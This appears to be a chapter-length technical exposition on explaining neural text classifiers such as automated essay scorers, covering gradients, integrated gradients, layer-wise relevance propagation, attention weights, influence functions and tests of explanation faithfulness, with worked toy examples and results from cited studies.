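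## Tracing a prediction back through the network

The supplier of an essay scorer, or a university that runs its own, has the network's parameters and can record every number the network computes when it scores an essay. Most methods that use this access assign a number to each word, as sampling does, but they need far fewer runs. Influence functions instead identify the training examples that shaped a prediction.

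### Gradients

A short formula reproduces the toy classifier. Let *a* be 1 if "not" is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and let *b* do the same for "bad":

*f*(*a*, *b*) = 0.5 + 0.1*a* + 0.4*b* − 0.8*ab*

This gives the same four outputs as before, and the last term is the joint effect of the two words.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input. Each slope measures how fast the output would change if that input moved slightly and the others stayed put:

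slope for "not" = 0.1 − 0.8*b*

slope for "bad" = 0.4 − 0.8*a*

At the full phrase, both *a* and *b* are 1, so the gradient is (−0.7, −0.4). The deletion scores are the same because the toy output changes linearly as either *a* or *b* falls to 0. A real network's output changes along a curve, so its gradient at a given text may be very different from the effect of deleting a word.

The inputs of a real classifier are the numbers in its token embeddings. One backward pass, the same calculation used to adjust the parameters during training, gives the slope for every number. A common way to get one score per token is to multiply each slope by the matching embedding number and add up the products for that token. For a 400-word essay, this takes one forward run and one backward run, compared with 401 forward runs to test the effect of deleting each word separately.

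Gradients miss an input's contribution where the output has levelled off, a problem called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient attributes nothing to *x*, although *x* produced the entire output. Similarly, an essay scorer could reward the first ten linking words and ignore the rest. For an essay with twenty, the gradient for linking words would be zero, wrongly suggesting that they did not affect the score.

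The squeezing formula that produces probabilities also saturates, with a slope of 0.25 at a probability of 0.50 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. This shrinks every word's score by the same factor without changing their ranking, and explaining the unsqueezed score *z* instead of the probability avoids the problem. Saturation inside the network is harder to deal with because it affects some words more than others. Slopes in deep networks can also change erratically between nearly identical inputs, and Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) attribute noisy word scores to this in *AttnLRP*.

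### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to average the slopes over a whole journey instead of reading them only at the end. The journey starts from a baseline *x*′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and runs in a straight line to the actual input *x*:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the path completed. In the saturation example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives *x* its full credit of 1.

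For "not bad" with the blank text as baseline, *a* and *b* both equal α along the way:

"not": ∫₀¹ (0.1 − 0.8α) dα = 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3

"bad": ∫₀¹ (0.4 − 0.8α) dα = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0

The two scores add up to −0.30, the difference between the outputs for the full phrase and the blank text. This property, called completeness, holds for any network whose slopes exist almost everywhere:

Σ IGᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)

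The scores match the Shapley values here, but the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input with value 1, because it is the smaller one along the whole path from the baseline, whereas Shapley values split the credit equally. The researchers call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

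Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check that the scores add up as completeness requires. With only ten points, their summation formula gives toy scores of −0.34 and −0.04, which add up to −0.38 instead of the required −0.30.

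The scores add up correctly for every baseline, so passing this check does not show that a baseline is a good one. If the path starts with both words half visible, where the toy formula gives 0.55, the scores become −0.25 for "not" and −0.10 for "bad". "Bad", which previously had no effect, now counts against the negative label. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, though they acknowledge that this is not a valid input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that users seldom have a known correct explanation against which to tune the baseline, even though the choice can matter a great deal.

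The points along the path are not valid inputs either, since no comment contains half of the word "not". As a result, two classifiers can give the same output for every possible comment but have different integrated gradients. For example, replacing *ab* with *a*²*b* in the last term of the toy formula leaves the outputs for the four possible texts unchanged, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, but changes the integrated gradients to −0.43 for "not" and +0.13 for "bad". The deletion scores and Shapley values stay the same, because those methods run the classifier only on the four texts.

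Integrated gradients has a strong mathematical basis. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives the formula from several sets of requirements. Such derivations show that the method is a natural choice within its class, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each derivation fixes that class and the path from baseline to input in advance. None of the derivations determines which baseline is suitable for an essay.

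Like LIME, the method can reveal shortcuts that a network has learned. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. It sensibly credited "how many" in questions about numbers, but it also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, starts with the output and divides it among the units of the last layer. Each unit then divides its share among the units that fed it, and so on back to the words. The total should stay the same at every layer:

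Σ relevance of the words = … = Σ relevance in the last layer = output

In a layer that adds up weighted inputs, unit *i* receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / (*z*ⱼ + ε)) × *R*ⱼ

Here *z*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ is unit *i*'s contribution to unit *j*, *z*ⱼ is the sum of all the contributions, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a unit receives 3 from "boring" and −1 from "clear", for a sum of 2. If the later layers have assigned it a relevance of 4, it passes 6 to "boring" and −2 to "clear". The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions were 3 and −2.9, the sum would be 0.1, and a relevance of 1 would become 30 for "boring" and −29 for "clear".

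Most layers also add a constant that does not come from any word, and this constant absorbs some of the total relevance. In the toy classifier, the starting value of 0.50 is such a constant.

Transformers pose a further problem because attention multiplies the share each token receives by the vector it supplies, and both depend on the text. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention and normalisation (a step that rescales the vectors) as the main reasons simple gradient explanations are unreliable. Its version of LRP treats the attention shares as fixed numbers, so all the relevance goes to the vectors. Achtibat and colleagues' version, AttnLRP, gives half to the vectors and half to the shares, then traces the shares' half back through the calculation that set them.

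The toy formula also contains a product, −0.8*ab*. Splitting it equally gives each word −0.4, for totals of 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 for "not" and 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for "bad". If *a* counts as a fixed setting, the whole −0.8 goes to "bad", and the totals are +0.1 for "not" and −0.4 for "bad". Both versions conserve relevance, so conservation is not a basis for choosing between them.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result of the equal split also depends on the order in which a programmer arranges the multiplications. Its example is the product of 2, 3 and 4. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the 4 receives half of the relevance and the other two numbers receive a quarter each. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 receives half, although the product is still 24.

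| Order of multiplication | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Setting any one of the numbers to zero reduces the 24 to zero, whichever order the network uses. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised the same objection to earlier versions of LRP: two networks with identical outputs for every input can receive different explanations.

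In Achtibat and colleagues' tests on movie reviews, removing the words AttnLRP picked out changed the prediction more than removing those picked out by integrated gradients or the fixed-share version. A study by You and colleagues instead compared the two LRP versions on BERT sentiment classifiers by how well they agreed with deletion scores. The fixed-share version did better, mainly because of the middle and late layers. But deletion scores are an imperfect standard because they count joint effects more than once, as they do for "not bad". Arras and colleagues found that AttnLRP did well on BERT and Llama 3 models but worse than two older methods on GPT-2, and they could not explain why. A supplier that wants to use LRP would have to test it on the scorer it sells.

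*Revisiting LRP* adds that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignore the numbers that encode each token's position, which breaks conservation. If an essay scorer used the positions of the last tokens as a measure of length, an explanation that ignored position would not show this.

LRP's main advantage is speed, because it needs about one forward and one backward pass for a text of any length. It used to require special code for each type of network, but *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a version that follows the record of operations standard deep-learning software already keeps. LRP also assigns relevance to units inside the network. Achtibat and colleagues used this to find a unit linked to cold places in a language model that completed "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". When they switched that unit off and strengthened one linked to sweets, the model wrote about a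 candy store instead.

### Attention weights

Attention looks like a ready-made explanation, because the network itself assigns each word a percentage. The main dispute about it concerns recurrent networks, the word-by-word type that Almutairi used. The network produces a vector *h*ₜ and a relevance score for each word *t*, converts the scores into shares αₜ as a transformer does, and mixes the vectors:

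*h* = Σₜ αₜ*h*ₜ

The output layer computes the label from *h* alone, and a heat map of the weights αₜ shows how much of each word's vector went into *h*. However, a recurrent network's vector for "lecture" already contains information from the words around it, so a high weight on "lecture" need not mean that the word itself mattered.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. They first measured agreement using rank correlations. For movie reviews, attention had a correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion scores. For online posts about baseball and hockey, both correlations were about 0.1. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65 on both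 collections, which suggests that the weaker agreement in the original network is largely due to its mixing of neighbouring words.

They then shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even when one word had held most of the weight. In a third experiment, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, and they often found some. In one negative movie review, the word "waste" originally had a high weight. An alternative set emphasised "was" instead, and the probability of a positive label remained 0.01.

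For example, suppose a comment has two words whose vectors would contribute 2.0 and 2.1 to *z*. Weights of 90% and 10% give a *z* of 2.01 and a probability of 0.88. Reversing the weights reverses the heat map, but *z* rises only to 2.09 and the probability to 0.89 because the two contributions are so similar.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the other experiments. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. An average movie review has 179 tokens, so many different sets of 179 weights can produce the same single-number prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

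"Attention is not not Explanation" reports four tests of attention weights. The first replaced the learned weights with equal weights and retrained the network. The second trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention varies by chance. Attention was fairly stable on short sentences about films, but it varied widely for patients without diabetes in a set of hospital records. The third trained an entire network to imitate the original's outputs while giving words very different weights. The fourth used weights from these networks to guide a simpler model that reads each word without its context. If the weights identify useful words, the simpler model should perform better with them.

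The table shows F1 scores on tasks about hospital records and films. The adversarial weights in both rows come from the same networks.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network, learned weights | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Full network, equal weights | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Full network, adversarial weights | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
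| Simple model, equal weights | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Simple model, own learned weights | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Simple model, weights from the full network | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Simple model, adversarial weights | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The learned weights helped the simple model more than equal weights did, so they carry information about which words are useful. The adversarial weights made the simple model much worse on three of the four tasks. But the third row supports Jain and Wallace, because networks with very different attention performed about as well as the originals on every task except diabetes, and even there a milder version matched the original F1 score. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that such results should give pause to anyone who looks to attention for one true, faithful explanation of a model's predictions.

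Attention weights do not establish why the network labelled a particular comment as it did, but they can indicate which words tend to be useful for a task. For that reason, *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) still describes them as useful for diagnosing faults, such as a model attending to the wrong part of a text. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested people's trust and reliance on tasks where attention does agree with other importance measures, and concluded that it still did not work as an explanation. Trust differs from faithfulness, though, because people can trust a wrong explanation.

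Attention percentages are even weaker evidence in transformers. A transformer computes many sets of them per text, and after the first layer they refer to vectors that already mix several words. Attention rollout multiplies the percentages across layers to trace them back to the original tokens, but it leaves out the vectors' content and the small networks between attention steps. The percentages also have no sign, so a large share for "not" in the new vector of "bad" would look the same whether "not" raised or lowered the probability of a complaint.

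### Attention in studies of student comments

Studies of student feedback mostly add attention to improve accuracy. Almutairi says the attention layer focuses on the words that best indicate sentiment. The evidence is a comparison with logistic regression, which cannot isolate the effect of attention because the two models differ in almost every other respect too. Almutairi also compared the models on eight invented sentences, such as "The lecture was not engaging but informative". This is a sensible way to study how outputs respond to wording, but it does not test whether the attention weights explain those outputs.

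*Attention-aware with stacked embedding for sentiment analysis of student feedback* (2024) combines several attention calculations with several recurrent networks and reports 95% accuracy. Its stated reason for using attention is to capture the context of a comment. Accuracy alone does not show whether the attention weights would faithfully explain the model's predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test would be an easy first check for any such classifier, because it requires only one more round of training. A classifier of course comments may well fail it. The film sentences in the table average 19 tokens, about the length of a short course comment, and learned attention improved the F1 score on them by less than 0.01. If a classifier does just as well with equal weights, a heat map of its attention is not worth showing to a lecturer.

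### Influence functions

A teacher who doubts a score may want to see which previously marked essays led the scorer to give it. An exact answer would require removing each training essay in turn, retraining the scorer and comparing the results. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect without retraining. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, adapted them to text classifiers:

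influence of example *i* = *g*(test) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(*i*)

Training minimises a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct ones. The gradient *g*(*i*) lists how the loss on training example *i* changes with each parameter, and *g*(test) does the same for the prediction under study. *H* is a table of how each entry of the gradient, averaged over the training set, changes with each parameter. Its inverse is used to calculate how the parameters would shift if example *i* were given slightly more weight in training. If an example has a positive influence, removing it from the training set should make the model less confident in its prediction.

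A scorer that gives every essay the same mark illustrates the influence estimate. The mark is the one that minimises the squared error on the training essays, so with training marks of 2, 3 and 4 it is the average, 3. The influence calculation predicts that removing the essay marked 4 would lower the result to 2.67, but retraining on the other two gives 2.5. The estimate is off because it treats the removal as a tiny change, when that essay is a third of the training data. With 10,000 essays, the error would be negligible for this scorer.

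For BERT, the estimates can also be wrong because the theory guarantees accuracy only if the loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and training has reached that point. BERT meets neither condition, so Han and colleagues added a correction that makes *H* invertible. To test the estimates, they removed different tenths of the 10,000 training examples, retrained the model each time, and measured the average change in its confidence on 50 film sentences. They did the same for a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another.

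| Training examples removed | Sentiment | Whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive influence | −6.0% | −11.6% |
| Most negative influence | +0.2% | +2.0% |
| Influence nearest zero | −1.3% | +1.0% |
| Random tenth | −1.7% | +0.1% |

Removing the examples with the most positive influence clearly had the largest effect, but even that lowered the sentiment model's confidence by only six points on average. Each removal also took out 1,000 examples at once, so the experiment does not establish that the top three on the list influenced the prediction most. Presenting a student with three marked essays as "the reason" for an automated grade would go well beyond what this evidence supports.

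Lists of influential training examples are better suited to finding patterns. Han and colleagues examined a case where BERT correctly decided that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". In the training pairs that most supported this decision, the two sentences shared many words, and in one pair they were identical. This suggests that the model relied partly on word overlap, which word scores for the input itself could not easily reveal. Similarly, if the training essays that most influenced a scorer's high marks were nearly all long, an examination board would have reason to test whether the scorer relies on length.

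Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes on a single graphics card to compute the influence of 10,000 training examples on one prediction, even after freezing eight of BERT's twelve layers to save time. At that rate, 300 contested marks would take about 50 hours. Showing students the results also raises a privacy problem, because the influential essays are other students' work. If the scorer is a general language model with a rubric in its prompt, there may be no marked training essays to list, only the enormous body of text the model was trained on.

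## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Nobody knows the true reasons for a neural network's output, so we cannot check an explanation against them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that human judges cannot solve this problem, because anyone who understood a model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. People's ratings of an explanation therefore measure only its plausibility.

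Measuring whether an explanation improves people's decisions does not test its faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlights do not show how the model reached its output.

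Every test of faithfulness is therefore indirect and depends on an assumption about how models work. Some tests assume that two models with identical outputs compute them in the same way, so a faithful method must explain both models identically. Integrated gradients fails such a test on the toy classifier, because replacing *ab* with *a*²*b* changed the word scores but none of the four outputs. But the assumption is doubtful, since two networks can reach the same outputs through different calculations. Other tests assume that a model treats similar texts similarly, so the explanations for a comment and a near-copy with the same label should match. Tests that delete words assume that each word contributes independently of the others, which is false for "not bad".

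Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation leaves out part of the model's calculation. They recommend measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model and kind of text, instead of declaring it faithful or unfaithful. A method that does well on film reviews may do badly on essays, so a school needs results for the scorer it uses.

### Deleting the highlighted words

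If the highlighted words drove the output, deleting them should change it, and keeping only those words should preserve it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, use one measure for each expectation. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives its chosen label for the text *x*, and let *r* be the highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

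A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. The toy classifier gives "not bad" a 0.20 probability of being negative, so it labels the phrase positive, with a probability of 0.80.

| Highlighted words | P(positive) without them | Comprehensiveness | P(positive) with them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "bad" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
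| both | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0 |
| none | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

"Not" scores better than "bad" on both measures. But the full phrase, which most readers would highlight, has lower comprehensiveness than either word alone, because deleting only "not" leaves a complaint, while deleting everything leaves a neutral blank. Highlighting nothing also gives better sufficiency than highlighting one word. When words work together, these measures can give a better score to an explanation that separates them.

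Most explanation methods score every word instead of highlighting a few. To test these methods, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. The table shows their findings for a BERT-based classifier of film reviews. The second column shows how highly each method ranked the words that people had marked as evidence.

| Source of word scores | Agreement with human highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
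|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random numbers | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention's highlights agreed best with people's, and LIME's agreed barely better than random numbers, yet deleting the words LIME highlighted changed the prediction most. Choosing a method by how sensible its highlights looked would therefore have meant choosing attention. The test somewhat favours LIME, because LIME also computes its scores by deleting words.

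### Texts unlike the training data

A classifier trained on complete comments has had no training on comments with half their words missing. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the problem with a BERT model trained to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain a label, a researcher replaces the word with BERT's mask token and records how the output changes. Every explanation therefore depends on the model's output for the mask token by itself. Because that token never appeared in the training data, the output reflects the random starting values and the training settings, not anything the model learned about sentiment.

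Hase and colleagues accept that the measured change is a fact about the trained model. They object that people expect an explanation to describe what the model learned from its data, whereas the measured change partly reflects accidents of training.

As a remedy, they add a damaged copy of every text to the training data, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets and improved accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points. On yes/no questions about a passage, it also lowered LIME's comprehensiveness score from 0.52 to 0.36 and that of integrated gradients from 0.17 to 0.12. Much of LIME's apparent faithfulness to the standard model had come from the way that model reacted to damaged text.

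Hase and colleagues also compared the usual methods with a crude random search, which tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best test score. With the same computing budget, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. Only their own method consistently beat random search. It makes small changes to a set of words and keeps each change that raises the score. Because the method searches for high scores on the test, its success matters only if the test is sound. Hase and colleagues therefore recommend the method for models trained on damaged texts. A supplier could train an essay scorer that way, but a school that can only submit texts and read scores could not.

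Retraining can also avoid the problem. In ROAR, a test that Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, the tester removes the top-ranked features from all the training data, trains a new model and measures the loss of accuracy. The new model has been trained on text with gaps, so a large loss suggests that the removed features carried important information. However, the test evaluates many explanations at once, so it cannot show whether the explanation of one student's essay is right. It can also miss words the original model used. If comments often contain both "boring" and "dull", a model retrained without "boring" can rely on "dull" and stay just as accurate.

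### Planted shortcuts

A tester can also build a model with a known reason for some of its outputs. For example, the tester could add the made-up word "zorb" to a random selection of training comments, label all of those comments negative and train the classifier. If adding "zorb" to a clearly positive comment makes the classifier label it negative, the classifier has learned to rely on that word. A faithful explanation of that label should rank "zorb" as the most important word.

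*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) sets out a protocol of this kind and applies it to the four most popular ways of scoring words in text classification. Some configurations that earlier researchers had dismissed were better at finding the shortcuts than more highly regarded ones. A method's settings therefore need testing as much as the method itself.

The result also depends on the type of shortcut. If a comment contains two planted words and either one is enough for a negative label, deleting one word at a time misses both, as it does with the two adjectives in the beer review. If the label requires both words, deletion finds them easily. Essay scorers also have shortcuts, such as length, that do not involve any particular word. A supplier could plant a length shortcut by raising the marks of the longest training essays, then check whether its explanations reveal it.

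### Random weights and repeated runs

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simpler check for image classifiers, which involves replacing the trained parameters with random numbers and generating the explanation again. An explanation that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the model learned. Pham and colleagues ran this kind of check on text when they tested averaged word replacement. After they randomised the output layer, the score for "hot" stayed near zero.

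Passing the check proves little, because an explanation can depend on the model's parameters and still be wrong. For example, a program that calculated correct word scores and then reversed every sign would pass.

Comparing repeated runs has a similar limit. A program that always highlighted the longest word would give the same result on every run but reveal nothing about the model. These checks can therefore rule out a bad explanation, but passing them doesn't confirm that an explanation is good.

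### An evaluation on detectors of AI writing

*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) applied several tests to LIME, SHAP and anchors. The three detectors date from 2019 to 2023, and the machine-written texts came from the early 2023 version of ChatGPT, so the results do not cover the detectors now on sale. The study is still useful because few people know which words should reveal machine-written text, whereas most earlier tests used film reviews, where anyone can guess which words should matter.

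The texts were 305 answers to questions, each 50 to 150 words long. The detectors labelled 99%, 92% and 74% of them correctly.

In a test called the pointing game, Schoenegger and colleagues built hybrid documents from random sentences written by people and by ChatGPT. If a detector labelled a hybrid machine-written, the word that the explanation scored highest should have come from one of ChatGPT's sentences. SHAP's top word came from the right kind of sentence in 69% of hybrids, compared with 57% for random scores and 55% for LIME. With the most accurate detector, SHAP reached 81%, compared with 64% for random scores. The test assumes that a detector bases its label on sentences of the matching kind, which is more reasonable for a detector that is right 99% of the time than for one right 74% of the time.

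Three further tests measured stability. The table gives averages over the detectors.

| Method | Pointing game | Agreement between repeated runs | Agreement after a small edit | New ending gets more credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.565 | −0.167 | −0.139 | 0.498 |
| LIME | 0.546 | 0.136 | 0.394 | 0.587 |
| Anchors | 0.589 | 0.160 | 0.210 | 0.289 |
| SHAP | 0.692 | 0.695 | 0.596 | 0.774 |

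In the two agreement columns, 1 means identical explanations and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The small edit replaced one token without changing the detector's label. For the last column, a language model rewrote the end of each text until the label flipped. The new ending must have caused the flip, so its words should score higher on average than those in the unchanged beginning. With SHAP, they did in 77% of cases.

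SHAP's results agreed between runs largely because this version groups the tokens by a fixed rule and does no random sampling. It therefore gave identical results for the two detectors whose own outputs did not vary. The third detector uses random numbers, and SHAP's agreement for it after a small edit was only 0.08, compared with 0.90 and 0.81 for the others.

SHAP did worse on the deletion test. Masking the ten tokens that SHAP ranked highest lowered accuracy by 50.4% on texts that the detectors had labelled correctly, but masking ten random tokens lowered it by 51.2%. As Schoenegger and colleagues point out, missing words may themselves look like a sign of human or machine writing. This makes deletion tests particularly hard to interpret for these detectors.

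They also tested whether explanations helped people predict what a detector would do. Thirty-six students with a background in computer science guessed its labels for a set of documents, saw explanations for similar documents, and then guessed again. Each student saw explanations from only one method.

| Method | Correct before explanations | Correct after | "I understand why", out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
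| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 |
| Anchors | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 |

The small gains with SHAP and anchors could be due to chance, but the loss with LIME was statistically significant. Yet the students rated LIME's explanations the most useful. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that this mismatch arises partly because LIME's display shows only ten words, while SHAP's shows a score for every word. They advise against showing any of these explanations to untrained users. Staff who saw them in a misconduct hearing could become more confident but less able to judge what the detector had done.

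### A network trained to explain another network

Most faithfulness tests produce a number, so a developer can train a network to produce explanations that score well. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepFaith*. They ran existing explanation methods on many texts and kept the explanations that scored best on ten faithfulness measures. Their network first learned to imitate these explanations, then learned to score words so that the total for any group of words rises and falls with the effect of hiding that group.

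Guo and colleagues tested the result on a transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Five of their ten measures show how much the choice of test matters:

- Deletion hides tokens from the highest score down and averages the output that remains. Lower is better.
- Insertion starts from an empty text, restores tokens in the same order and averages the output. Higher is better.
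- Faithfulness correlation hides random groups of ten tokens and correlates each group's total score with the fall in the output. Higher is better.
- Infidelity does the same with random groups of any size. Other researchers use this name for an error, but here it is a correlation, so higher is better.
- Monotonicity correlation hides a fixed series of groups and compares their order by total score with their order by how much the output varies. Higher is better.

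The last column gives each method's average rank among the nine methods across all ten measures, where 1 means it ranked first on every measure. Occlusion hides one piece of the text at a time, and Gradient SHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Faithfulness correlation | Infidelity | Monotonicity correlation | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
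| DeepFaith | 0.189 | 0.806 | 0.162 | 0.047 | 0.203 | 2.1 |
| Occlusion | 0.210 | 0.760 | 0.119 | 0.308 | 0.071 | 3.6 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.210 | 0.760 | 0.117 | 0.301 | 0.066 | 4.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.655 | 0.819 | 0.102 | 0.052 | 0.979 | 5.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.307 | 0.766 | 0.061 | 0.128 | 0.037 | 5.6 |
| LIME | 0.638 | 0.817 | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.075 | 6.8 |

DeepFaith has the best average rank, but it is second to last on infidelity. Kernel SHAP is the best of the nine methods on insertion and the worst on deletion. A supplier using either method could truthfully advertise the good result and leave out the bad one.

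The average rank also counts some evidence more than once. Region perturbation, a measure not shown above, is the average drop in the output as tokens are removed in order of score. Deletion measures how much of the output remains under the same procedure. For each of the nine methods, the two numbers add up to 0.94 or 0.95, so they are effectively one measurement. Two more of the ten measures are close variants of it.

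The comparison is also uneven because DeepFaith's training rewards the same kind of correlation that several of the measures use, while LIME and Kernel SHAP ran with only ten variants of each text. Yang and colleagues found Kernel SHAP unstable even with 200 variants of much shorter reviews, so the low ranks of LIME and Kernel SHAP here are weak evidence of how well they could perform with a normal number of variants.

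Guo and colleagues argue that one ideal set of scores would do best on all ten measures and could therefore stand in for the missing true explanation. Their proof requires scores between 0 and 1 whose sums rank every group of words by its effect. No such scores exist for the toy phrase. Hiding "not" lowers the probability of a positive label by 0.70, while hiding both words lowers it by only 0.30, so "not" alone would need a higher score than the two words combined, which is impossible when no score is negative.

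DeepFaith's clearest advantage is speed. In a news-classification task it took 0.4 milliseconds per text, compared with about 112 for LIME, partly because it does not run the classifier. For the same reason, if a supplier updated its essay scorer without retraining the explainer, students would receive explanations of the old version.

### Disagreement between methods

Without an agreed test, a user who gets different explanations from two methods has no obvious way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022. They compared the top features, their order and their signs, and found that popular methods often disagree. In Camburu and colleagues' film review, for example, the top two words by deletion score and the top two by Shapley value share only one word.

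Swamy and colleagues (2022) found similar disagreement in education when they applied five explanation methods to models that predict whether students will pass an online course. The choice of method affected which behaviours looked important more than the choice of course did. These models use records of clicks and video views, not text, so the results apply only indirectly to essay scorers.

Explanation methods can agree and still be wrong, because methods that alter the text in similar ways can share the same error. A developer can also deliberately train a model so that its explanations mislead people.

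Explanations can disagree even when the method stays the same and only the model changes. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved, and checked by computer, that when features rise and fall together, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to every model and also stay the same after retraining, unless it leaves those features tied. An essay's length and its number of different words are a likely example. Two equally accurate scorers, trained from different random starting values, may rely on these features to different degrees. If one relies more on length and the other more on vocabulary, a faithful ranking must order the features differently for each.

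In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings of feature importance in 68%. They propose training 25 or more models and averaging the importance scores, so that interchangeable features receive roughly equal scores. This would help an examination board that wants to know what scorers of a certain type tend to use, but not a student appealing a mark, because the average may not describe the particular scorer that gave it.

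### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more basic limit, which applies to a single model and a single input. It covers Shapley values, integrated gradients and any other method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness is defined as for integrated gradients, except that the baseline may be an average over many inputs. Linearity means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score must depend only on its own function.

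They make two further assumptions. First, the feature can vary within some range around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside that range. Second, the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with a few straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

Suppose that a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near its present input, such as whether a slightly longer essay would get a higher or a lower mark. The user sees only the feature scores. Let *p* be the chance of recognising a model that raises the mark and *q* the chance of recognising one that lowers it, each for the least favourable model of its kind. Then

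*p* + *q* ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives *p* = *q* = 0.5, so the feature scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

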